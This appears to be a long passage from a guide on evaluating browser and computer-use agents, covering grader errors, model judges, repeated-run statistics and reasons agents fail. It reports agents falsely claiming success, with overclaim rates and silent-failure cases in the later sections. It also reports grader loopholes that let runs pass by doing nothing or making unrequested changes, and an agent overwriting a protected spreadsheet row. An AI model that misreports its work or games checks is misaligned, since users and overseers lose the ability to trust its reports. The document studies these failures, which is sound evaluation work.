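People tend to investigate an agent's failures but not its successes, so false passes can go unnoticed for a long time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports one by WebArena's model judge. The agent had to find how long it would take to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the judge accepted the answer. The agent never stated a total, so the judge had to add the two numbers before comparing the sum with the reference.

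The same judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Text matching also allowed irrelevant material, so an agent could pass by copying everything on the page. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading errors raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The effect was much larger on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are impossible, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

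Graders that depend on live websites can instead score agents too low. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

### A mutation test of WorkArena's grader

Programmers use mutation testing to find out how good a set of tests is. They put a deliberate fault into a working program and see whether the tests catch it. In 2026, Abrich applied the idea to graders by planting a mistake in a correct run to see whether the grader catches it.

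For WorkArena's forms, the main experiment went as follows:

1. Start from a run that fills in the requested fields correctly.
2. Make an edited version that also fills in one field the task never mentions, with a value different from its default.
3. Carry out both versions in the browser, each from a fresh start.
4. Read the saved records through ServiceNow's data interface, to confirm that the requested values are right and that the extra value is stored.
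5. Call WorkArena's own grader once, after submission, and compare its verdict with the evidence from step 4.

Step 4 is needed because an edit can be harmless. If the website discarded the extra value, the grader should pass the run.

Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, using 28 fields with three starting conditions each. Of these, 36 pairs gave usable results, covering 12 fields on two forms. The grader passed all 36 edited runs. Of the other 48 pairs, 27 failed a configuration check because WorkArena gave each hardware task a new serial number, and 21 involved fields that the run couldn't edit.

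WorkArena has a safeguard against this error. A script on the form monitors the fields outside the task and sets a warning flag if one of them changes. The grader gives no credit if it finds the flag. But the script stores the flag in the page's memory, and submitting the form loads a new page, so the flag is usually gone by the time the grader checks for it.

A second experiment on the same 12 fields called the grader after every entry, which is closer to how WorkArena normally runs:

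| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | All rejected |
| Dropdown | Last | 4 | All rejected |
| Text box or link to another record | Last | 8 | All passed |

The difference probably comes from when the browser reports a change. It reports a change to a dropdown as soon as the agent chooses an option, but a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves the box. If the text box is the last field, the cursor leaves when the agent clicks "Submit", and the new page erases the flag almost immediately.

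The software that runs WorkArena grades once per step, and a step can contain several actions. If an agent fills in the form and submits it in a single step, the form is checked only after submission, and that check missed all 36 extra fields. Harnesses that let agents batch their actions are the most affected by this problem.

Abrich fixed the problem in a copy of the grader by keeping the flag in the browser's local storage, which survives a page load. The repaired copy rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. The grader could instead compare every other field in the saved record with its default. This would avoid relying on a script in the page, but Abrich didn't test it.

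When the planted error was missing or incorrect work instead, the grader rejected 84 of 93 WorkArena runs. The other nine deserved to pass because they left out a field whose default was already the right value. The grader was therefore good at checking the requested change but poor at detecting unrequested ones. The 150-run audit found no wrong verdicts in this suite, but it covered only failures, so it couldn't have found the loophole.

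The tests for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, accepted a repeated payment request or a repeated song because they never counted the new records. With one extra line for each type of task, requiring the right number of records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the result of 36 out of 36 shows that a loophole exists but not how often agents end up using it.

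### Models as judges

A model judge reads the instruction and the trajectory and decides whether the run succeeded. It can accept routes that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't need a new script for each task. *AgentRewardBench* was the first large test of such judges on web agents. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs from five suites for success, side effects and repetition. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. Lù and Kazemnejad found that rule-based graders tended instead to reject successful runs.

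Newer judges do much better on ordinary runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone runs, and the best was right 90.9% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of verdicts before discussing them, so there is little room left to measure improvement. The best judge was one of the simplest, with a plain prompt and 48 screenshots.

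Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, report false-pass rates of at least 45% for the judge used with WebVoyager, at least 22% for the later WebJudge, and close to zero for their own. Their judge first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the standard. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, scores the run against them, and checks separately for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate. These choices are sensible, and the criteria seem to account for about half of the improvement. The comparison may favour the new judge somewhat, since its developers ran the test and it uses a newer model (GPT-5.2) than the standard versions of the other two.

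Judges do worse when a failed run looks like a successful one. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to record two similar tasks and then swapped the instructions. Each swapped recording shows finished work that doesn't match its instruction, such as a logo with a pentagon instead of the requested triangle. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, averaged 80.9% across the correct and incorrect runs in the harder set.

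That average hides large differences in the kind of error:

| Judge | Correct runs accepted | Incorrect runs rejected | Average | Score given to an agent that truly completes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, no tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 66.2% |

The last column applies the formula given earlier. The first and third judges have similar averages but would score the same agent 25 points apart. Opus 4.7 would come close to the true score only because its two errors cancel at 50%.

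The harder set contains only runs on which three other models together got at least 6 of 24 verdicts wrong, and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% on the easier set. But more failures will probably be near misses as agents improve, since most of the imperfect runs in the office study described earlier ended with a confident report of success.

Unrequested changes are especially hard for judges to spot. Abrich notes that the best judge both rejected the run and named the right type of mistake in only 24.1% of the *AgentHorizon* runs with a harmful side effect. Comparing database states would catch many of these side effects directly.

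### What a judge needs to see

When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their audit, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of false fails detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet. Without the images, the judges often had no evidence that the original grader was wrong.

A grader needs more than the final screenshot. Wang and colleagues found that giving it 48 screenshots instead of one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. But with the total number of pixels held constant, 192 tiny screenshots gave results 3 to 4 points worse than 48 larger ones.

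Screenshots don't capture all the evidence a grader needs. *WindowsWorld* (2026) describes false passes, in which an action seemed to succeed while another window hid the real state, and false fails, in which the agent reached the right state and then minimised the window. A judge for browser tasks should therefore receive the stored record along with the screenshots.

Evaluators also need a reliable standard for testing the judge. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a judge that chose among several runs of each task had a measured accuracy of 78.4% when checked against OSWorld's scripts. After people inspected the disagreements, the figure rose to 92.8%, because the scripts were wrong in many of those cases.

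### A procedure for testing a grader

The first step, before testing any agent, is for a person to complete every task by hand. This exposes broken tasks and tests the grader, which should pass each completed run. Any completed run it rejects is a false fail.

Next, the evaluator gives the grader some correct variants and some planted errors. For the train claim to Leeds, these might be:

| Run | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would show |
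|---|---|---|
| Opens the form from a bookmark | Pass | The grader requires one route |
| Types "46.8", which the portal stores as 46.80 | Pass | The grader compares the typed text |
| Does nothing and reports success | Fail | The grader relies on the agent's message |
| Stops at the review page | Fail | The grader doesn't check the claim's status |
| Stores the date as 9 March | Fail | The grader converts dates wrongly |
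| Files the correct claim twice | Fail | The grader doesn't count new claims |
| Files the claim and deletes the August draft | Fail | The grader ignores other records |
| Fills in an optional field that the employee didn't mention | Fail | The grader checks only the requested fields |

The evaluator should confirm from the database that each planted error took effect before counting a pass as the grader's mistake. Planting one error at a time helps, because the grader may fail a run with two errors after detecting only the easier one.

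The last three rows need the same check as the form tests, which compares the full database before and after the run. The evaluator excludes differences that don't matter, such as automatic record numbers, and the grader accepts only the changes on an approved list. If a task has several correct outcomes, the list has to include all of them, or the check will create false fails.

Planted errors find loopholes, but they don't show how often real agents run into them. To estimate that, people should label a random sample of real runs, both accepted and rejected, without seeing the grader's verdicts. *CUA-Universe* (2026) did this with 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were full successes, so the judge was slightly too strict.

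Checking a small sample of verdicts can't show that the grader's error rate is very low. If reviewers find no errors in n verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 verdicts and 1% for 300.

The evaluator should publish both error rates with their counts, and the original score beside any corrected one. When the grader changes, the evaluator should regrade the saved runs of every agent in the comparison. Otherwise a new agent may appear better than an old one only because the grader stopped rejecting correct work.

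## Repeating runs and reporting the result

Even with a perfect grader, one correct run of the expense claim doesn't show that the agent would file the same claim correctly the next day. The model chooses its actions partly at random, pages load at different speeds, and an unclear instruction can lead the agent to a different result each time. One run per task can give a fair estimate of the average success rate, but it can't tell a user whether an agent that scores 50% completes the same half of the tasks every time or completes every task half the time.

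### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has a 50% success rate, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs (pass@3) is 87.5%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 12.5%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three figures, so a score means little unless the reader knows which measure it is.

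Pass@k suits a tool that a person supervises, as long as the person can recognise a good result and easily discard the others. This is true of drafting a slide but not of filing an expense claim. Pass^k suits unattended work, and k should be roughly the number of times the agent does the job before somebody checks. An agent that files one claim each working day and gets 98% of them right has a 67% chance of completing 20 in a row without an error (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

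To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is C(8, 3) ÷ C(10, 3) = 56 ÷ 120, or 47%. The evaluator then averages the estimates across tasks. Raising the suite's average success rate to the power k would give the wrong answer, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, but cubing its average success rate gives 12.5%.

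### Repeated runs on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents several times on the same OSWorld tasks. With ten runs per task, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness completed about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% in every run (pass^10). It completed about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others, so a single run on one of those tasks is a poor guide to the next.

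The researchers also ran three models three times per task under different conditions. The last three columns show the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Model | Average single run | Original tasks | Cosmetic changes to the screen | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

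Sonnet succeeded on all three runs of a task significantly less often when two of the runs included cosmetic changes irrelevant to the task. Repeating a run on an identical screen may therefore overstate how consistent an agent will be on a real computer, where small details change from day to day.

Clearer instructions helped all three models. In one task, the original instruction was to add a researcher's entry from Google Scholar to a spreadsheet. The new version named the file, the six columns and which version of each citation count to use. Some of the apparent inconsistency had come from agents interpreting the instructions in different reasonable ways when the grader accepted only one. However, a model rewrote the instructions with access to the grading script, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the script checks. An evaluator should remove accidental ambiguity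 before measuring consistency, and test deliberate ambiguity separately with a user who can answer questions.

Repeated runs are still necessary when the model's randomness is reduced. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. When the researchers set it to zero for three small open models, the share of tasks completed on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

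Agents can also learn from earlier attempts. When GPT-5 received a plan drawn from its previous runs and then a refined one, its share rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Sonnet's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. Each repeat should therefore start without notes from the previous run, unless the product being tested normally keeps them.

Newer models are also inconsistent. In Artificial Analysis's browser office study, 46% to 71% of the points four models lost were on items they got right at least once. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, has 100 everyday tasks with short requests and untidy folders of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents using leading models failed to complete about four in ten of these tasks. The study covered 12 models and 53,100 runs, and Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026)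 lists inconsistency among its main findings. ShellBench tests general office work, so its results are only indirect evidence about browser agents. The Princeton leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* has stopped adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability.

Three runs per task are enough to reveal large inconsistencies. Proving that an agent is reliable takes many more, since ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

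### An invented evaluation, worked through

The results in this example are invented. An evaluator gives an agent 50 form tasks on a simulated expense portal, then repeats them with a session warning that clears a field. The agent runs each task once in each condition to keep the arithmetic short.

| Result | Tasks | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the form | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
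| Also got every field right | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73.8% to 93.0% |
| Also left no unrequested or unsafe change | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69.2% to 90.2% |
| Met every requirement with the dialog | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52.2% to 77.6% |

The main score is 82%. Of the nine failures, two were in navigation and five were in form entry. In the other two, the agent filled in the form correctly but also made an unrequested or unsafe change. Two is a minimum for such changes, because the other seven failed runs may also contain them, and the evaluator should check those runs too.

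The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result. For an observed rate r in n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), works badly for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. For 48 successes in 50, its upper limit is 101.4%.

Retention is 33 ÷ 41, or 80.5%. To find out whether the fall could be chance, the evaluator compares each task with itself:

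| | Succeeded with the dialog | Failed with the dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without it | 31 | 10 |
| Failed without it | 2 | 7 |

The agent lost ten tasks and gained two. The other 38 had the same result both times, so they give no evidence about the direction of any change. If the dialog made no difference, each of the 12 changed tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, is:

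p = 2 × [C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + C(12, 2)] ÷ 2¹² = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.039

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used an approximation that works well when many tasks change. Here it would give a p-value of about 0.021, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The intervals for 82% and 66% overlap, but this doesn't contradict the paired test, which compares both conditions on the same tasks and so removes differences in difficulty between tasks. The separate intervals don't account for this pairing.

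### What the evaluator may conclude

The evaluator may conclude that the dialog probably made this agent less successful on tasks like these. Its success rate fell by an estimated 16 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 29 points, so the true effect could be minor or severe.

Chance probably explains the two gains and some of the ten losses, so the result doesn't show that the dialog caused all ten. It also doesn't show how the agent would handle a different dialog or how often it would complete the same claim several times in a row. Another agent that completed 38 of the 50 clean tasks might be just as good, and the evaluator would need a paired test to compare the two.

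A single grading error could also change how people read the result. If one of the ten lost runs turned out to be correct, the split would be nine to two and p would rise to 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence would be only slightly weaker, but a report that gave only "significant" or "not significant" would change from the first to the second. Publishing the four counts lets readers see how little the evidence changed. If an evaluator tests 20 kinds of dialog and none has any effect, about one should still produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

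Running each task three times would produce 150 results per condition, but they would still come from 50 tasks. Runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so using 150 as the sample size in the Wilson formula would make the interval too narrow. The evaluator should instead calculate a success rate for each task and base the interval on how those rates vary. To compare two conditions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the number of successes per task. In this test, a fall from three successes to none counts for more than a fall from three to two, while a test of perfect consistency counts both the same.

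### When the agent reports success but has failed

An agent's closing message affects whether the user checks the work, so its accuracy needs a separate score. In the office study, agents reported 349 of 400 imperfect attempts as done. In StressWeb, they claimed up to 5.3 successes for each real one.

The evaluator first decides from the stored record whether the run succeeded, then reads the message. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, sort the reports on incomplete work into three types. Applied to a claim with a blank project code, they would be:

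| Type of report | Example message |
|---|---|
| Admission | "I submitted the claim, but the project code is blank." |
| Omission | "Your claim number is 5512." |
| Overclaim | "I submitted the claim with all the details you gave me." |

Smyth and colleagues asked coding agents to review sets of files and used the agents' tool calls to check which files they had opened. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that they had missed files. Grok 4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%, but Grok failed to disclose the missed files in another 65.9%, while Opus never did. Counting only explicit overclaims would therefore have ranked Opus as more misleading than Grok, when Grok was misleading more often overall.

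These agents worked with files, not websites, and failing to open a file is different from failing to complete a form. The method still transfers well because a browser test also has a record to compare with the agent's message. An admission should count only if it names the actual problem. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit by ending every run with "please check the details".

Two rates answer different questions:

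False completion rate = failed runs reported as done ÷ all failed runs

False share of "done" reports = failed runs reported as done ÷ all runs reported as done

Suppose the invented agent reports "done" for all 41 successful clean runs and for seven of the nine failed ones. Its false completion rate is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, which shows a developer how rarely the agent reports its failures. Its false share is 7 ÷ 48, or 15%, which is the chance that a "done" message is wrong when a user reads it. A more capable agent would have a lower false share even if it never reported a failure. The evaluator should also count successful runs that the agent reports as failed, because an employee who believes such a message may file a second claim.

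*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents in simulated customer service falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. Advani suggests that the telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though one type of task isn't enough to establish the cause.

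Advani also asked five older models to identify the false reports. They did only modestly better than guessing, because they treated confident language as evidence of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which the agents themselves treat an intermediate result as proof of the final one. A browser agent makes this mistake if it takes a click on "Submit" as proof that the portal saved the claim.

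Silent failure does more harm than admitted failure because the employee doesn't know which claims to fix. An employee who learns that a claim failed can file it by hand that day, but one who reads "done" may find out only when the payment doesn't arrive, perhaps after the claims deadline.

False reports also reduce the value of the true ones. Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes and filing one by hand takes five. If the hypothetical agent reported all nine failures, the employee would spend 45 minutes refiling them. Because it reports seven of them as done, the employee also has to check all 48 "done" reports, which adds 96 minutes. The total is 141 minutes, more than three times what it would be with accurate reports, but still less than the 250 minutes needed to file all 50 claims by hand.

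*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 679 of the user complaints it examined (10.3%) were about agents that misreported what they had done. People who post complaints aren't a random sample of users, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions.

### The study behind a September headline

Developers' claims about a product are different from an agent's report on its own run. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* covered a study of 45 agents, none of which scored the full 20 points. The headline adds "despite claiming they can", which readers could take to mean that the study caught agents falsely reporting success.

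Decodo, a company that sells web-access services, ran the study. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that the company awarded up to two points in each of ten categories for how clearly the developer's public documents described a function. Researchers then tested in practice what Decodo, in a column for The Next Web, calls "a handful of the boldest claims". Most didn't hold up, and one agent completed two of ten tasks.

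The scores out of 20 therefore mainly measure documentation. The average of 0.43 out of two for transactions shows that few developers clearly documented that their agents could make purchases, but not how often agents failed at the checkout. The practical tests are more relevant, but two successes in ten tasks give a Wilson interval of 6% to 51%, and Decodo chose the claims it tested. In its column, Decodo also attributes many failures to CAPTCHAs and blocked pages, which are the problems its own products address. It may be right, but the study provides little evidence of how often agents complete forms or falsely report that they have.

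### Cost and time per verified success

The cost of an attempt leaves out the money spent on failures. A better measure is:

Cost per verified success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of verified successes

Time per verified success = total time of all attempts ÷ number of verified successes

The totals include failed runs and retries, and a success counts only if it passes the full check. Suppose the invented agent's clean runs cost $0.40 and take three minutes each, while its runs with the dialog cost $0.50 and take four:

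| Condition | Total cost | Total time | Successes | Cost per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $20 | 150 minutes | 41 | $0.49 | 3.7 minutes |
| With the dialog | $25 | 200 minutes | 33 | $0.76 | 6.1 minutes |

The dialog raises the cost per attempt by 25% but the cost per success by 55%. A company should also include the cost of having employees check and repair the agent's work, which will often be larger than the cost of running the model.

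Agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost and speed. In the office study, an attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 17 times as much as one with GPT-6.1 Terra, although their scores were equal. Artificial Analysis puts the time per task at 1.9 minutes for Terra, 7.8 for Opus and 60.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It calculates these times from the amount of text each model produces and its output speed, so they leave out time spent waiting for pages. An evaluator should measure from the user's instruction to the agent's closing message, because the user waits for pages too.

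### What a published result must disclose

Dong and colleagues recommend version numbers for tasks, environments and graders, and logs complete enough for someone else to replay a run. Developers often publish much less, especially on safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agent products, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

A published result should include at least the following:

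| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Suite and version, number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, and any exclusions with reasons |
| Environment | Live, copied or simulated; test dates; starting state and how it resets |
| Agent | Exact model version, reasoning setting, harness version and active safeguards |
| Access | Page view, screen size, permitted actions, code and network access |
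| Instructions | Full prompt, including any advice about dialogs or asking permission |
| Limits | Step, time and cost limits, and the share of runs that reached each one |
| Repeats | Runs per task, whether the score is an average, pass@k or pass^k, and any memory kept between runs |
| Grader | Method and version, with false-fail and false-pass rates and the counts behind them |
| Main result | Strict completion with its count and 95% interval; partial score separately |
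| Stages | Number of runs that reached the form, got every field right and left no unrequested change |
| Dialogs | Type, trigger and acceptable responses; clean and disturbed scores; tasks lost and gained |
| Safety | Unsafe actions, refusals, needless questions and missed confirmations, with each serious case described |
| Agent's own reports | False completion rate and false share of "done" reports |
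| Cost and time | Totals and amounts per verified success, with the date of the prices |
| Independence | Who ran and paid for the test, and any stake they have in the result |
| Evidence | Where to find the trajectories, final records and grading code, or why they are private |

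## Why agents still fail

In 2026, some people who examined computer-use agents called the problem solved, and others called it far from solved. Both groups had reasonable evidence, but it came from tests that used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

### Solved, or far from solved

The best evidence that AI agents have solved computer use comes from the December study by Artificial Analysis, in which the top agents scored 98% on office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The firm says other public browser benchmarks are also close to saturation. Furze (2026) reached a similar view in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, published in September, soon after the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Furze, an author and consultant, regularly uses a Claude browser extension to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. This experience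 involves websites that weren't built for testing, but one person's use is weak evidence about error rates, especially because regular users learn which tasks to give an agent.

When Steelman Labs published *Computer use is far from solved* in July 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and the best result on Agents' Last Exam was 26.2%. The company argues that agents did well on earlier suites because those mostly had static pages, clean text descriptions and a small set of allowed actions. Steelman Labs is developing its own computer-use model, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that the usual approach is a dead end. But other people measured both scores, so this interest is more a reason to doubt the company's explanation than its figures.

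Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing unlike numbers:

| Comparison | Office tasks | OSWorld 2.0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | 98% (partial) | 20.6% (strict, June) | 77 points |
| Partial scores | 98% | 54.8% (June) | 43 points |
| Partial scores, newer model on OSWorld 2.0 | 98% | 77.9% (Fable 5.1) | 20 points |
| Strict scores, newer model on OSWorld 2.0 | At least 96% | 41.7% (Fable 5.1) | At least 54 points |

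Using the same kind of score removes 34 points of the gap, and a newer model removes up to 23 more. The second figure is probably too high, because Anthropic modified some of the tasks for its run. The last row matters most to someone who needs finished work, and the gap there is still more than 50 points.

Task length probably explains many of the remaining failures. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

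Most of the failures of the best agent in June must have had causes other than changes during the run. It left about 86 of the 108 tasks unfinished, but new messages arrive partway through only ten tasks, and only six have a screen that keeps moving.

### Actions that have no effect

When an agent clicks a button and nothing happens, it should notice that the page looks the same and try something else. In their audit of 150 failed runs, Dong and colleagues found that failing to do this was the most common problem. They assigned each of the 122 genuine failures to the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful:

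| Earliest decisive error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept returning to a failed plan without finding another | 20 | 16.4% |
| Broke a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8% |
| Execution and grounding: wrong target, faulty command or lost information | 17 | 13.9% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Planned around a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
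| Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only nine of the 122 failures began with the agent choosing the wrong place or control on the screen, so choosing targets more accurately would have prevented few of them.

The first two rows are hard to tell apart. The first covers agents that had a workable plan but didn't notice that their action had failed, and the second covers agents that couldn't think of an alternative. Both failures look like repetition in a recording, and the two model judges agreed only moderately on the causes of failure (a kappa of 0.41). The combined figure of 46% is therefore more reliable than the figure for either row, and it is close to the 43% in the WebArena-Lite audit. Most of the 150 runs came from a collection published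 in 2025, so the counts mainly describe older agents.

These loops probably happen partly because the agent's history records the click but not its failure. To detect the failure, the agent has to notice that the screenshots from before and after the click are the same, and some harnesses discard the older one.

### A page that changes before the click

When an agent works from screenshots, the page can change while the agent is reasoning about what to do. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel-booking site. The agent correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. If the pop-up moves at 50 pixels a second and the model takes four seconds to respond, the click lands 200 pixels from the button.

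Sending several actions in one call makes an agent faster overall, but it can also make the agent more likely to act on an outdated view of the page, because the agent chooses the last action based on how the page looked before the first.

Dialogs that expire cause a related problem. Dong and colleagues propose a measure of how promptly an agent responds to them:

Critical-window slack = (R − r + 1) ÷ R

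R is the number of rounds in which the agent can observe and act while the control is available, and r is the round in which it takes the right action. An agent that never takes the right action in those rounds scores zero. If the session warning on the expense portal lasts for six rounds and the agent clicks "Stay signed in" on the second, its slack is (6 − 2 + 1) ÷ 6, or 83%. Counting rounds keeps hardware speed from affecting the score. But a real warning lasts 60 seconds regardless of how many rounds the agent completes, so the evaluator should also report how often the agent missed the deadline in real time.

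Steelman Labs considers slow reactions a central weakness of browser agents. It cites WebGames, a set of simple tasks that need the reaction time and motor control of an average web user. People succeed more than 95% of the time, and models do far worse. The company argues that larger models won't close this gap, because the loop of taking a screenshot, reasoning and acting is too slow. This is plausible for tasks with moving targets, but most business forms stay still. For the expense claim, slow reactions would matter mainly when a dialog expires or the page is still loading.

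### Habits that override feedback

Agents sometimes receive the information they need but carry on as before. In StressWeb, a notice telling agents to double-click recovered only about 5 of the 28 points they lost when a control changed. *OSWORLD 2.0* similarly reports that agents notice a problem but don't reliably change their plan. In a task about purchase orders, agents built an early decision into the plan and often didn't fully correct it when later evidence contradicted it.

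Training is a plausible cause. A model has learned from a huge number of pages on which a single click presses a button, and one notice that a button needs a double click may not outweigh that. But the evidence is indirect, because the agent might instead have overlooked the notice, or read it and then forgotten it. An evaluator could separate these cases by reading the trajectory. If the agent's notes mention the double click and it then clicks once, training is the better explanation.

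### Small errors over many steps

Errors add up over the steps of a task as they do over the fields of a form, except that an agent can also repair them along the way. Suppose each step has a chance e of introducing an error that would spoil the result, and the agent later repairs a share q of those errors. If errors are independent, the chance of completing a task of n steps is:

Completion rate = [1 − e(1 − q)]ⁿ

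With an error on 1% of steps, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| Half | 86% | 20% |
| Four fifths | 94% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 85% |

The two lengths are roughly the averages for an OSWorld task and for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0 when it could take only one action per step. Being able to repair errors helps modestly on the short task and very much on the long one, so a suite of short tasks reveals little about an agent's ability to do it.

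The formula fits the published scores fairly well. An agent that completes 80% of 30-step tasks should complete about 9% of 318-step tasks if its rate of unrepaired errors stays the same (0.8 to the power of 10.6). The leading agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* scored between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the new tasks in single-action mode. Task length alone could therefore account for most of the drop in scores. This is only a rough check, because struggling agents take more steps, so some of the length results from failing.

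Tasks that people finish quickly can take agents many steps. The agents averaged more than 150 steps on about four fifths of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Of these tasks, 11.1% were easy for agents, with an average partial score above 70%, while 44.4% were hard, with an average below 30%. An agent working from occasional screenshots can't reliably close a moving pop-up or check an edited video, though a person does both without much thought.

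### Lost constraints and hidden information

Long tasks also require an agent to remember what it has learned. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents often keep this information only in their reasoning or in a compressed summary of it, and details from early in the run can disappear before they are needed. In the benchmark's expense-claim task, Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence across many screens, but the exact daily allowances and attachments were no longer correct when it submitted the form.

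In the purchase-order task, a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is working on another request. A later message revises the budget and the conditions on suppliers. Agents tended to disregard these messages. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval. Both runs failed, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

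Agents also tend to guess when information is missing. In an application for a DS-2019, a US document for exchange visitors, the weaker agents submitted incomplete forms, although they could have asked the simulated user for the missing financial evidence.

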